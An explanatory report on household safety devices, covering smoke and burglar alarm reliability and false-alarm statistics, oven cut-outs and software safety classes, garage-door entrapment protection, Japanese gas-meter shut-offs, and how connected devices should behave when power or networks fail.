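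Fire statistics can also miss some of the benefit of smoke alarms, because they leave out cases where an alarm wakes someone who puts out a small fire without calling for help. A national survey from 2004 and 2005, which Ahrens cites, found that households handled 97% of home fires without the fire service.

The homes and their residents also differ. Codes have long required mains-powered alarms in new construction, so part of those alarms' good record may come from newer wiring and building materials. Figures from single states suggest such differences are large. In 2025, only 14% of the Arkansas homes that had fatal fires had working smoke alarms, according to the Arkansas Department of Public Safety (2026). If 84% of all Arkansas homes had a working alarm, which is CPSC's national estimate, a home without one was about 32 times as likely to have a fatal fire. The NFPA's 60% corresponds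 to a factor of only 2.5.

The Arkansas ratio includes the chance of having a fire at all, whereas the NFPA compares only homes that reported one. Even so, alarms can't account for most of a 32-fold difference. Homes without working alarms probably have more fires, or residents who find it harder to escape. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether a badly burnt alarm had worked. NHPR (2026) reported that of the 14 New Hampshire homes with fire deaths in 2025, 4 definitely had working alarms, 6 had none, and the status of the other 4 was unknown.

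A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. In *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*, DiGuiseppi and colleagues (2002) describe a programme that gave out about 20,000 alarms in randomly chosen deprived areas of London. Fire injuries did not fall compared with similar areas that received none, mainly because few households had installed the alarms and kept them working. The trial is therefore better evidence about giving out alarms than about the effect of working ones.

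The NIST fire tests are better evidence on that question because they measured how much time the alarms gave people to escape. Working alarms very likely save lives, but the 60% figure does not measure the size of the effect. Alarms also do little for some victims. People who died despite a working alarm were more likely than other victims to have been near where the fire began, to be at least 75 years old or to have a disability.

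### Ignoring and silencing alarms

People who leave an alarm connected may still stop responding to it. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. Most of the others responded to every alarm or to none.

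Results from real workplaces are more mixed. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined collision alerts at US air traffic control centres. Nearly half the alerts were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore them. This may be because controllers can look at the radar and judge for themselves. People at home can check a smoke alarm in a similar way if they are in the kitchen frying bacon, but not if they are asleep upstairs.

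Fire statistics suggest that ignoring a smoke alarm is less common than not having a working one. Chatham County reports that 9% of the people who died in US homes with working alarms from 2018 to 2022 had been alerted but failed to respond. Earlier false alarms may explain why some of them didn't respond, but people also fail to react to danger for other reasons, as do bystanders who never press a stop button.

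Manufacturers try to keep people from removing batteries by giving them an easier way to stop the noise. Many alarms have a "hush" button that silences them for a few minutes. The Nest Protect, a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm from Nest Labs, let its owner silence it by waving an arm instead of climbing on a chair to reach a button.

In April 2014, Nest stopped selling its Protect smoke alarm after its own tests showed that nearby movement could accidentally activate the feature that let people silence the alarm with a wave. This might have delayed the alarm in a real fire. The following month, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 440,000 units. Nobody had reported an injury. Owners did not have to return their alarms, because Nest disabled the feature with a software update. Alarms that were not connected to the internet kept the fault until their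 owners connected them or disabled the feature.

The recall shows that a feature meant to reduce one failure can introduce another. Waving was supposed to mean that a person had checked and found no danger, but the sensor only detected movement, and people are likely to move a lot when there is a fire. The fault was systematic, so a second Nest Protect in the same room might have fallen silent too. A button is less convenient, but people are much less likely to press it by accident.

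### How burglar alarms detect an intruder

The simplest burglar sensor has a magnet on the door or window and a switch next to it on the frame. The magnet holds the switch closed. When the door opens, the magnet moves away and the switch breaks the circuit. In a basic wired system, a cut cable also breaks the circuit, so the control panel registers it as an open door. The sensor has almost no threshold to set, but it reacts the same way to a burglar and to a resident who forgot to enter the code.

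Most motion sensors detect the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off. A lens divides the room into zones, and a person who walks from one zone to the next makes the reading rise and fall. To reduce false alarms from pets and draughts, the installer can make the sensor less sensitive or set it to report movement only after the reading has risen and fallen several times. Either change gives a burglar who moves slowly, or whose clothing is close to room temperature, a better chance of getting past.

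Older video systems detect changes between one image and the next, so a moving shadow or a car's headlights can trigger them. Newer ones use a classifier that scores how likely each image is to contain a person. The manufacturer or the user sets the score at which the system raises an alarm. A classifier can ignore most cats and shadows, but darkness, rain or an unusual camera angle can lower the score for a real intruder.

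Faulty equipment is often not the main cause of false burglar alarms. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2011), a US Department of Justice guide for police, lists user errors, such as wrong codes and open windows, among the main causes, along with faulty equipment and poor installation. Roaming pets and helium balloons also set off alarms. One British study cited there attributed about half of activations to user error.

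### Why most burglar alarm calls are false

Even a good alarm produces mostly false calls when burglaries are rare. Imagine 100,000 homes with alarms. Each has a 1% chance of a burglary in a year, the alarms detect 95% of burglaries, and each home has one false alarm every four years that leads to a police dispatch. In a year there are 1,000 burglaries, of which 950 lead to a dispatch. There are also 25,000 false dispatches. The share that is real is:

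950 / (950 + 25,000) = 3.7%

About 96% of burglar alarm dispatches are false, even though the alarms detect nearly every burglary and each household has only one false dispatch every four years. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every burglary would raise the share of dispatches that are real to only 3.8%.

Police records give similar results. Sampson estimates that 94% to 98% of alarm calls are false in most places, based on data mainly from 1999 to 2006. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* gives a more recent figure.

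| City and year | Alarm calls | Calls with evidence of a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, 1999 | Thousands | 0.3% |
| Eugene, Oregon, 2001 | 5,944 | 10 arrests |
| Dallas, 2004 | 62,000 | 2.8% |
| Seattle, 2023 | 13,000 | Under 4% |

Eugene's figure covers only arrests, whereas Seattle's also includes crimes that led to a written report. If a siren scares off a burglar who has left no mark on the door, police will probably record a false alarm. The calls also include those from businesses, which may have up to three times as many false alarms as homes. These figures therefore support the general result of the example but can't confirm its assumptions. The assumed burglary risk of 1% is lower than the US rates Sampson gives for 2004, which ranged from 2.3% of households in suburbs to 4.2% in cities.

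The alarm industry prefers to measure dispatches per system per year. In the example this is 0.26, which sounds much better than 96% false, though both numbers are correct. Dispatches per system is the better measure of how often an average customer causes a police visit, and it allows a fair comparison between alarm companies of different sizes. The percentage of calls that are false indicates what an officer should expect on arrival. If better installation halved the false alarms, dispatches per system would fall to 0.13, but 93% of calls would still be false.

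Police workload can also grow while the rate of false alarms per system falls, if more people buy alarms. In Arlington, Texas, police responses to residential alarms rose by 494% between 1985 and 2001. Sampson therefore advises police to look for cities that have reduced the total number of false alarms, not just the rate.

Each false alarm call takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. At that rate, Seattle's 13,000 calls in 2023 would have taken more than 8,000 officer-hours, or the work of about four full-time officers. The US had about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion.

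### Verifying an alarm before calling the police

A second check can remove many of the false calls. If an operator in the example looks at video after each alarm and passes on 95% of the real burglaries and 5% of the false alarms, police receive about 900 real calls and 1,250 false ones. The share of calls that are real rises from about 4% to 42%, but the number of burglaries not reported to police through the alarm also rises, from 50 to about 100.

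The operator's judgement has a threshold too. The table adds a more lenient operator and a stricter one, with burglary numbers rounded to the nearest ten.

| Check | Real calls | False calls | Share of calls that are real | Burglaries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 25,000 | 4% | 50 |
| Passes 99% of real and 20% of false alarms | 940 | 5,000 | 16% | 60 |
| Passes 95% of real and 5% of false alarms | 900 | 1,250 | 42% | 100 |
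| Passes 80% of real and 1% of false alarms | 760 | 250 | 75% | 240 |

Compared with no check, the lenient setting removes 20,000 false calls and misses about 10 more burglaries. The strict setting removes only 1,000 more false calls than the middle one and misses another 140 burglaries. The best setting depends on what else the police would do with the time saved.

Some cities require burglar alarms to be verified before police respond. Salt Lake City introduced such a rule in 2000, and Sampson reports that cities with these rules typically saw alarm calls fall by around 90%. Salt Lake City's police gained the equivalent of five full-time officers and answered other calls faster. In October 2024, Seattle's police stopped responding to alarm company calls based only on a door or motion sensor. They now require supporting evidence such as audio, video or an eyewitness, but still respond to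 all panic alarms. In a statement published by the local broadcaster KIRO 7, the department blamed most false calls on residents and employees who tripped a sensor by accident.

The alarm industry objected. A campaign page, *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, described the 4% figure as "their numbers not ours" and asked whether readers wanted to risk being part of it. This is a fair question for a customer whose alarm has no camera, but that customer also loses when officers are busy with false alarms elsewhere. Even a fast response may not catch the burglar, since police and insurers in New South Wales have reported that most burglaries are over within five minutes.

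A police department could cut calls by 90% by ignoring nine alarms out of ten at random, so a fall of that size does not by itself show that verification works. Better evidence would be the share of the remaining calls that are real and the number of burglaries the check missed. Audio did badly on the first measure in the police figures that Sampson collected in 2006. Even after an operator had listened to live sound from the building, 80% of calls were false in London, 82% in Salt Lake City, 92% in and around Burien, Washington, and 96% in Fremont, California. Microphones and software may have improved since then, but Seattle would need newer evidence to support its decision to accept audio.

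AI now does some of this checking. The software looks for a person in the video and discards the alarm if it finds none, often before a human operator sees it. Vendors commonly advertise that it removes 90% or more of false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how often it discards real ones. As the table shows, a company can remove more false alarms by making the filter stricter.

The other error, discarding the alarm from a real burglary, is much harder to measure. A vendor that tries its software in 1,000 homes like those in the example will see about 250 false alarms in a year, enough for a reasonable estimate of how many the software removes, but only about ten burglaries. A filter that wrongly discards one burglary in five would still have an 11% chance of reporting all ten. Before relying on such a filter, police would need results from many thousands of homes, or from staged break-ins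 at night, in bad weather and with the intruder's face covered.

Burglars can also adapt. If police come only when software detects a person on camera, a burglar can cover the camera or enter through a room without one. The alarm company can limit this risk by sending the alarm to a human operator whenever the camera is dark, blocked or offline. This would remove fewer false alarms, but covering the lens would no longer be enough to prevent a police call.

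## Automatic cut-offs in appliances, garage doors and gas supplies

An alarm doesn't help if the residents sleep through it or the police don't come. An automatic cut-off works without them, so it depends mainly on its own parts. An electric oven, for example, has several parts that each protect against different faults.

### An oven that gets too hot

In a typical electronic oven, the electrical resistance of a temperature sensor changes as the oven warms. A small processor, the controller, converts the resistance into a temperature and compares it with the one the user set. If the oven is too cool, the controller sends a current through the coil of a relay, which closes the relay's contacts and connects the heating element to the mains. When the current stops, a spring opens the contacts, so the heating element turns off if the controller loses power.

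Suppose a programming error makes an oven's controller aim for 2,000°C. A careful programmer would have made the software reject any target above the oven's maximum. Without that check, the heating element will stay on even though the sensor and relay work correctly.

A watchdog is a timer that forces a reset or the safe state if the controller stops signalling that it is running properly. The program might have to restart the timer every tenth of a second. If the program freezes with the heat on, the timer runs out and resets the controller, which switches off the relay. A watchdog won't help if the program has the wrong target, because the program is still running and keeps restarting the timer while the oven overheats. It can also miss a freeze if it shares a clock with the processor, because a clock failure stops both.

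The last protection is the thermal cut-out, a separate switch in the supply to the heating element. It often contains a bimetal disc that snaps open at a fixed temperature. The cut-out does not use the sensor, the program or the relay, so it can stop the heat if any of them fails.

This matters most when the relay welds shut. Small electric arcs can melt the contact surfaces as they open and close, and the contacts may eventually fuse. The element then stays on even after the controller stops the coil current. A well-designed program can detect the problem because the oven keeps getting hotter after the "off" command, but unless the oven has a second relay, only the thermal cut-out can stop the heat.

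| Fault | Electronic protection | Thermal cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor wire | Controller detects an impossible reading and switches off | Opens if the controller fails to act |
| Sensor reads 50°C too low | Often none | Usually stays closed, because the oven is not hot enough |
| Program freezes with the heat on | Watchdog resets the controller | Opens if the watchdog fails |
| Program runs normally but aims far too high | A limit in the program, if there is one | Opens |
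| Relay contacts weld shut | Controller can detect it but needs a second relay to stop the heat | Opens |
| Cut-out's own contacts weld shut | None needed until something else fails | Cannot open |
| Someone leaves a plastic tray in the oven | None | Usually stays closed |

Manufacturers have to set an oven's cut-out above its normal operating temperatures, which reach about 500°C inside some self-cleaning models. The cut-out therefore protects against an oven that heats uncontrollably, but not against burnt food or a melting tray.

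Some cut-outs close again when they cool. If the oven's relay has welded shut, the oven then reheats until the cut-out opens again, so the cut-out ends up controlling the oven's temperature. If this happens every ten minutes, the cut-out operates 144 times a day, and its own contacts may eventually weld. A cut-out that stays open until someone resets or replaces it avoids this and makes the fault obvious.

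### Software classes and self-tests

A manufacturer could save the cost of a separate cut-out by having software do the same job. The standard for automatic household controls, IEC 60730, divides software into three classes according to how much safety depends on it. Microchip's *Software Classes*, a guide from a chip maker, gives the definitions:

- Class A covers functions that nobody relies on for safety, such as the oven's clock display.
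- Class B includes code intended to prevent hazards if something other than the software fails.
- Class C includes code intended to prevent hazards without any other protective device.

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007), an interpretation of the appliance safety standard IEC 60335-1, requires class C software where a software failure would be hazardous by itself, and class B where it would be hazardous only in combination with another fault. For example, the software that keeps an oven from overheating could be class B if a thermal cut-out backs it up, but would have to meet class C without one.

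*What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), by the testing company Intertek, instead separates the classes by type of harm. It assigns protection against fire, shock and injury to class B, and protection against special hazards such as explosions to class C. By that description, an oven without a cut-out might need only class B, so a manufacturer also has to check the product's own standard.

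According to Intertek, a class B control must tolerate one fault and a class C control two. Class C usually requires two processing channels, or one channel with independent monitoring. Testers introduce faults to see whether the control still reaches its safe state. They also expose it to electromagnetic disturbances to check that its safety functions still work.

Safety software also has to test the hardware it runs on. Typical class B checks include:

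| Part | Check | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Store patterns of ones and zeros in its registers and read them back | A bit stuck at one value |
| Program sequence | Confirm that each step ran, in order and on time | Skipped or endlessly repeated steps |
| Program memory | Recalculate a checksum and compare it with the stored one | Altered instructions or settings |
| Working memory | Write test patterns and read them back | Damaged memory cells |
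| Clock | Compare it with a second clock or the mains frequency | A clock that runs too fast or too slow |

Software measures time by the clock, so if the clock runs at half speed, a 30-minute limit on heating lasts an hour. The checksum is a number calculated from the whole program, so a change in the program nearly always changes it. With a 16-bit checksum, random damage has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of going unnoticed.

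Manufacturers don't have to write these tests themselves. Texas Instruments (2024), for instance, supplies a library of class B self-tests with some of its processors.

The self-tests check for hardware faults, so a program with the 2,000°C error would pass all of them. The checksum would match because the faulty program is the one the manufacturer installed. To prevent such errors, the standard relies on careful development, which Intertek's evaluators check through the manufacturer's specifications, tests and version records. A bimetal cut-out would stop the overheating even if nobody had anticipated the error, so an inexpensive mechanical switch can be a better second layer than more software.

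### Network connections, remote starts and updates

A network connection lets people operate an oven from outside the kitchen and lets the manufacturer change the oven's software after the sale. Annex U of the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1 covers both. According to UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, the annex has three main design rules.

Manufacturers must keep network communication code separate from the rest of the software, so that a fault or attack in one is less likely to affect the other. Separation also has a practical benefit for them, because Annex U can apply to otherwise unrelated software that is not separate from the safety code.

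An appliance must operate safely without relying on remote communication. An oven can send its temperature to a phone, but it must be able to switch off without a command from an online service. If a cloud outage disables the app, the overheating protection should still work.

Local controls must take priority over remote ones. If someone in the kitchen turns the oven off, a command from a phone should not turn it back on.

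Annex U also requires the appliance to identify remote users or devices, verify their identity with cryptography, and check that they have permission. The annex does not list approved cryptographic methods, so manufacturers have to choose methods and keep them up to date. It does not apply if the appliance meets the safety standard without relying on software, or if the appliance only sends messages such as "cycle finished". Manufacturers can use the sixth edition only where the standard for that type of appliance has been updated to match it, so some new connected ovens may still follow older rules.

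These checks establish who sent a command, but not whether it is safe to carry out. The owner in Hunt's example, who turned on a stove with a towel on it, would pass them, and so would a language model acting for the owner. Many ovens therefore accept a remote start only after someone has pressed a button on the oven, and some cancel this permission if the door opens. If the permission is still active on one of these ovens, probably nothing has been put inside since the button was pressed. A hob has no door, so this method cannot detect a towel that lands on it after the button is pressed.

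Hunt reports advice to test connected products with every method of control they offer, including apps, timers and voice commands. Hunt also describes a security flaw that became a physical hazard. Someone showed that certain electric scooters could be made to accelerate and brake over Bluetooth during use.

A software update can remove protection from a product that was safe when sold. The 2007 IEC interpretation requires a new evaluation if a software change can influence the tests of protective circuits. But someone has to judge whether it can, and the smoke detector that went into standby after an update suggests that this judgement can be wrong. An update can also cause a common-cause failure by putting the same error into a million ovens on the same night. Manufacturers can limit the damage by updating a small group of appliances first and having each appliance test its protective functions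 before resuming normal operation.

A software update can't change the temperature at which a bimetal disc snaps open. The disadvantage is that the manufacturer has to replace the part to correct a badly chosen temperature.

### How a garage-door opener detects a child

Nobody counts the fires that thermal cut-outs prevent, because the only result of a successful cut-out is an oven that won't heat. The data on US garage doors are more useful, because officials counted child deaths before and after the government required a second cut-off.

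The first cut-off, force reversal, reverses a closing door if it hits something. The opener detects the contact when the motor slows down or draws more current. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2016) requires the reversal to begin within two seconds of contact and the door to then open fully. Testers set the opener's force to its worst setting and use a solid object one inch high on the floor, as well as objects at other heights. An opener that does not measure the door's position must also reverse a door that hasn't reached the floor within 30 seconds.

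A garage door that reverses when it hits a wooden test block may not reverse when it hits a child, whose body is softer. *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), a study in *Pediatrics*, tested 50 openers with a block of wood and a child-sized resuscitation mannequin. The door reversed on the wood in 88% of cases but failed to reverse on the mannequin in 40%, so at least 14 of the openers must have reversed on the wood but not on the mannequin. The soft chest probably gave way at first, so the force built up too slowly or stayed too low to trigger the reversal. The researchers suggested that owners test their doors with a large roll of paper towels instead.

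The second cut-off detects a child before the door touches them. A photoelectric sensor sends a beam of light, usually infrared, across the doorway to a receiver. If something blocks the beam, a closing door reverses and an open door won't close. Federal law required a second form of protection on openers manufactured from January 1993. According to CPSC's *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992), instead of a photoelectric sensor, manufacturers could use a pressure-sensitive strip on the door's edge or a wall button that a person had to hold down until the door closed.

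The current beam tests, in eCFR's *Requirements for photoelectric sensors*, include a six-inch-high white panel placed on the floor and a rod swinging through the beam. The sensor must also work with a 500-watt lamp shining at it from five feet away, since sunlight could otherwise keep it from detecting a blocked beam.

The opener must check the beam sensor at least once every time the door closes. If it finds a broken wire, a short circuit or a lost wireless signal, a closing door must open, and an open door may not close by more than a foot. Alternatively, the opener can require someone to hold down the wall button to close the door. Because the door won't close normally, the owner has a strong reason to fix a fault that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. For a sensor that develops one hidden fault per million hours, checking every 12 hours instead of once a year would reduce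 the average chance that it has a hidden fault at any given time from 0.0044 to about 0.000006.

The rule also requires the relays and switches in the protection circuit to survive a test of 100,000 operations, equal to about 68 years of use at four a day. If one later fails in a way that disables the protection, the opener must stop working with the door at or near the top. An open door is the safe state for a child underneath it, although it leaves the garage less secure against burglars.

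Someone closing a garage door with an app may be unable to see the door. For unattended closing, the 2016 rule requires a sound and a flashing light for at least five seconds before the door moves, in addition to the beam and force reversal. It doesn't allow unattended operation of one-piece or swinging doors.

### Child deaths before and after 1993

In a 2003 CPSC memo, *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents*, Hooper counted the deaths of children under 15 reported to the agency. The yearly rates are based on those counts.

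| Period | Reported deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 to October 1992 | 54 | 5.1 |
| November 1992 to November 1996 | 8 | 2.0 |
| December 1996 to December 2001 | 4 | 0.8 |

The middle row may include a few earlier deaths that the agency learned of late. The rate fell by about 84% from the first row to the last.

Deaths probably fell too fast for the 1993 rule to be the only cause. Openers can last 20 years or more. If owners replaced 5% of them each year, about two-thirds of the pre-1993 openers would still have been in use in mid-1999. Even if the new ones never trapped a child, deaths would have fallen by only about a third.

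The oldest openers were probably the most dangerous, and many were reaching the end of their working lives. CPSC's *To Save Lives Homeowners Should Replace Non Reversing Garage Doors* warned that some openers made before 1982 stopped the door without reversing it, and that owners could not upgrade them to the newer standard. New openers were also legally required to reverse on contact from 1991, two years before the beam was required. CPSC's *Government And Industry Move To Reduce Garage Door Opener Child Entrapment Deaths* describes a joint safety campaign in which the industry offered free warning labels and brochures on testing openers and teaching children about the danger. According to the manufacturers' association DASMA (2014), four states also required technicians to test the reversing mechanism of older openers they serviced.

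Publicity may have changed behaviour too. *15 YEARS AGO* (Wadsworth, 2007), a trade-magazine history, reports that the push for legislation began after two children died in separate garage-door accidents in the Minneapolis area on the same day in October 1988.

A later analysis, Kapp's *Pilot Impact Assessment of the Inherent and External Entrapment Protection Requirements* (2023), found a similar decline in fatal entrapments, from 63 in the decade ending in 1991 to 20 in the decade after. All reported entrapments, including non-fatal ones, fell from 104 to 66. But in a sample of hospital emergency departments, entrapment injuries rose from 8 to 24, which Kapp attributes to more garage door openers being in use. If that is right, the risk of death per opener fell by a larger proportion than the number of deaths.

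Kapp works for UL's standards organisation, which publishes the requirement under review, and manufacturers' representatives helped guide the study. Kapp acknowledges that the analysis didn't account for other causes of the decline and that much of the data depends on voluntary reports. The beam very likely saved lives, because it detects a child whom force reversal could miss, but the before-and-after figures aren't enough to tell how many.

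The beam does not prevent all accidents with newer openers. Of the 11 incidents for which Hooper had an installation date, 7 involved openers installed in 1992 or later. One death and one injury occurred with the sensor 21 inches above the floor instead of the required four to six. A father had installed one of these sensors himself. The electronic check cannot detect this mistake, because a beam at the wrong height still reaches its receiver.

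*Accidents Underscore the "Six-Inch Rule"* (Wadsworth, 2004) describes the death of a four-year-old boy in Colorado, whose mother found him pinned by his shoulders under a garage door. The door's sensors were about a foot above the ground, and its force reversal evidently had not freed him.

Two of the four deaths in Hooper's last period involved broken springs. These springs carry most of the door's weight, so if one breaks, the door can become too heavy for the opener to control. The beam and the force reversal both work by reversing the motor, so a broken spring can stop both from working.

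### Gas meters that shut off the supply

In Japan, nearly every home with gas has a microcomputer meter that measures the flow and closes an internal valve if the pattern looks dangerous. *Gas Appliance's Supervision and Diagnosis System* (Hayashi, 1990) described Tokyo Gas's version as a fail-safe system that shuts off the gas if the flow is very large or continues for an abnormally long time.

The Japan LP Gas Association's *Safety* lists further triggers for liquefied petroleum gas (LP gas) meters. Most customers receive this gas in cylinders. Another guide, *Gas Meter Safety Features*, adds a warning for small leaks.

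| Trigger | Possible danger | What the meter does |
|---|---|---|
| Very large flow | Broken pipe or a tap opened by mistake | Shuts off the gas |
| Unusually long use | Forgotten appliance or a leak | Shuts off the gas |
| Earthquake of 5 or more on the Japanese scale | Damaged pipes or fallen appliances | Shuts off the gas |
| Low pressure | Flames that go out, followed by unburnt gas when the pressure returns | Shuts off the gas |
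| Signal from a gas alarm | Gas collecting in a room | Shuts off the gas |
| Flow that continues for 30 days | Small leak | Shows a warning |

The Japanese earthquake scale measures how strongly the ground shakes at a particular place. Each gas meter has its own shaking sensor, so it can shut off the gas even if the quake has cut the power and telephone lines.

A meter can't directly distinguish gas burning in a heater from gas escaping through a hose. The time limit helps because people normally turn a heater off eventually, whereas a leak continues. The 30-day warning applies the same idea to much smaller flows. Households normally use no gas for some hours each day, so a flow that never stops suggests a leak. However, a continuously burning pilot flame can trigger a false warning, and a very small leak may be below what the meter can measure.

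After an earthquake, thousands of gas meters may shut off at once, far more than technicians could visit quickly, so residents can reset their own. They check that there is no smell of gas, turn off every gas appliance, and press the reset button on the meter. They then wait about three minutes without using gas, or less with some LP gas meters, while the meter checks for flow. If gas is still flowing, there is a leak or an open tap, and the meter shuts off again. Unlike the simple reset on a thermal cut-out, this reset includes a test of the household's pipes.

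A similar check might have prevented one of Japan's worst gas explosions. According to *つま恋ガス爆発事故* (2021), an article in the Japanese magazine 月刊フェスク, workers at a resort restaurant in Kakegawa left 31 of 99 gas taps open when they removed the summer cooking equipment in November 1983. Nobody noticed, because the main valve was shut during the work. When staff opened it about ten days later to use a water heater, gas poured out of the open taps. A gas alarm sounded, but the building still exploded, killing 14 people and injuring 27. The article says the disaster led to serious efforts to prevent LP gas leaks.

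### Gas accidents in Japan since 1979

The table comes from the *Annual Report on Liquefied Petroleum Gas (LPG) Related Accidents* by Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Institute (KHK). The report covers 1967 to 2013.

| Year | Accidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 793 | 63 | 825 |
| 1986 | 515 | 42 | 477 |
| 1989 | 306 | 36 | 327 |
| 1994 | 82 | 3 | 83 |
| 1997 | 68 | 6 | 64 |
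| 2005 | 105 | 1 | 58 |
| 2006 | 219 | 0 | 78 |
| 2013 | 206 | 3 | 52 |

The LP Gas Association says accidents fell to less than a tenth of their 1979 peak within ten years, after the government and industry promoted microcomputer meters and other safety devices. KHK's figures show a slower fall, to 39% of the peak by 1989 and below a tenth only in 1997.

Even so, this is a large improvement, and the meter plausibly caused part of it. But homes gained other protections in the same years. Gas alarms appeared in the early 1980s and eventually reached 81% of homes, according to the association. More appliances also had devices that shut off the gas when the flame went out. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare homes with a new meter to similar homes that did not yet have one.

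Later changes to stoves make the recent figures even harder to interpret. Newer Japanese gas stoves turn off if a pan overheats, the flame goes out or someone leaves a burner on too long. The association reports that fires from cooking stoves fell by 17.5% in the two years after these models were introduced. But *Prevention of accidents involving gas stoves etc* (2012), from NITE, Japan's product safety institute, counted 1,489 stove accidents in the five years to fiscal 2010, 58 of them fatal. It attributed at least 70% of the accidents to misuse or carelessness.

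The number of recorded accidents can also rise because people report more of them. KHK counts a gas leak as an accident even if nothing burns and nobody is hurt. Such leaks made up 91 of the 114 additional accidents in 2006, when the total more than doubled but nobody died.

Something similar happened with piped city gas. Japan's economy ministry, METI, reported in *2013 年の都市ガス事故について* (2014) that accidents had risen from 471 to 767 in a year, mainly because of a defect in one type of water heater, which manufacturers were finding during inspections. By 2020, the total had fallen to 339, with one fatal accident and 30 people injured, according to METI's *2020年の都市ガス事故について* (2021). Deaths are therefore a better measure than accidents, although there are now so few that one bad fire could double the number.

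The meter can't detect the cause of most of the remaining LP gas deaths. Carbon monoxide poisoning caused 15 of the 25 deaths from 2004 to 2013. An appliance that burns badly in an unventilated room may use a normal amount of gas for a normal length of time, so the meter doesn't close its valve. Two of the three deaths in 2013 happened this way, one in a bakery and one in a bathroom. The third victim was a contractor who broke a buried pipe while digging up a road, then climbed into the hole to stop the leak and suffocated. The pipe ran between the gas cylinders and the meter, so closing the meter's valve would not have stopped the gas.

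## What devices do when power, network or cloud service fails

Many connected devices depend on equipment elsewhere, unlike a Japanese gas meter, which has its sensor and valve in one box. A Wi-Fi heater may need mains power, the home's router, and the "cloud", meaning remote computers that the manufacturer runs or rents. Any of these can fail while the others keep working. If the cloud fails, the heater still has power and a good Wi-Fi signal, so it may not detect a problem.

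### Why no single default suits every device

The designer has to decide in advance what a device does after each kind of failure. The table gives a reasonable choice for six devices.

| Device | When power fails | When the network or cloud fails | Who suffers if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable heater | Turn off, and stay off when power returns | Turn off after a short time | Anyone in the building, if a fire starts |
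| Thermostat in freezing weather | Keep working on a battery | Keep the house above a minimum temperature | Babies and frail residents; the owner, if pipes burst |
| Front-door lock | Open by hand from inside, stay locked from outside | Leave the bolt where it is and accept a key | Residents trapped in a fire, or burgled |
| Burglar alarm | Run on a battery | Sound the siren locally and report through a second connection | A household whose burglary goes unreported |
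| Heated bed | Stop heating | Accept local commands, and return to a mild temperature after a time limit | A sleeper who can't feel the heat or move away |
| Home ventilator | Run on a battery and sound an alarm | Carry on unchanged | A patient who can't breathe without it |

A portable heater and a home thermostat need different defaults. The heater can safely turn off, but if a house's only heating turns off overnight at −15°C, the pipes may burst. Leaving the heating on permanently isn't safe either, so the safe state for a house is a range of temperatures.

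Some thermostats have a built-in minimum temperature. Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures* says that its Nest thermostats turn on the heating when the house gets too cold, even when set to "off". Mysa's *Freeze Protection* describes a similar feature that starts at 7°C. The Nest feature keeps working when the Wi-Fi is down, but the owner gets no message that the house has become dangerously cold. These features also need a working heating system, and most gas furnaces need mains power for their fans and controls.

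When a burglar alarm loses its connection, the cause could be a burglar or an ordinary internet fault. Suppose the 100,000 homes in the burglar alarm example each lose their connection to ordinary faults twice a year. If the alarm company treated every loss as a break-in, it would add 200,000 false alarms to the existing 25,000. It would do better to message the owner first and call the police only if there is other evidence of a burglary.

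### Locks, fires and intruders

A fail-safe lock opens when the power fails, so a burglar can walk in, perhaps after cutting the power. A fail-secure lock stays locked, which could trap people in a fire.

A fail-secure lock, which stays locked from the outside when power fails, can usually keep burglars out without trapping people inside during a fire. According to *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), from the door-hardware website iDigHardware, the electric lock on most of these doors only controls entry. The inside handle pulls back the latch mechanically, with or without power.

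US building rules support this design. A model code for houses requires that people be able to open the required exit door from inside without a key or any special knowledge or effort, according to the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's training slides, *2021 IRC Means of Egress* (2024). A door that opened only with an app or a spoken command would presumably fail this requirement, as would a lock that needs a key on both sides. iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012) advises against such locks on exit doors unless the local code specifically allows them.

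Electromagnetic locks are an exception because they hold the door with a magnet and have no latch for a handle to pull back. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* says they are only available as fail-safe locks. If a motion sensor normally releases the magnet, the door must also unlock when someone presses a button beside it, when the fire alarm or sprinklers activate, and when the power fails.

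For doors with a mechanical handle, The Construction Specifier concludes that the choice between fail-safe and fail-secure locks depends more on security than on fire safety. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) notes that fail-safe locks need continuous power. This makes them poorly suited to batteries. Many home smart locks instead use a small motor to turn an ordinary bolt. If the battery dies, the bolt stays where it was, and people can still turn it by hand from inside or with a key from outside.

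An inside handle still leaves some risks. A burglar may break a glass panel and reach through to the handle, and a resident with dementia may walk out at night. Firefighters may also have to break down a door that stays locked from outside. A smart home could unlock the door whenever a smoke alarm sounds, but nuisance alarms, such as those set off by burnt toast, are so much more common than fires that the door would usually unlock needlessly.

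### What the 2001 guidelines said

ISO/IEC TR 14762, the 2001 guidelines for home control systems, sets out principles for all connected products. If a device relies on the network to operate safely but can't check that the network is working, it should keep itself safe on its own. No command or series of commands, even an incorrect or unexpected one, should create a hazard. The device may stop working or enter a safe default mode.

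ISO/IEC give the example of an oven that turns on unexpectedly, either because a child presses the button or because a command arrives over the network. The manufacturer has to allow for both in the same way. On this view, a network connection adds another possible cause of an existing hazard rather than a new hazard.

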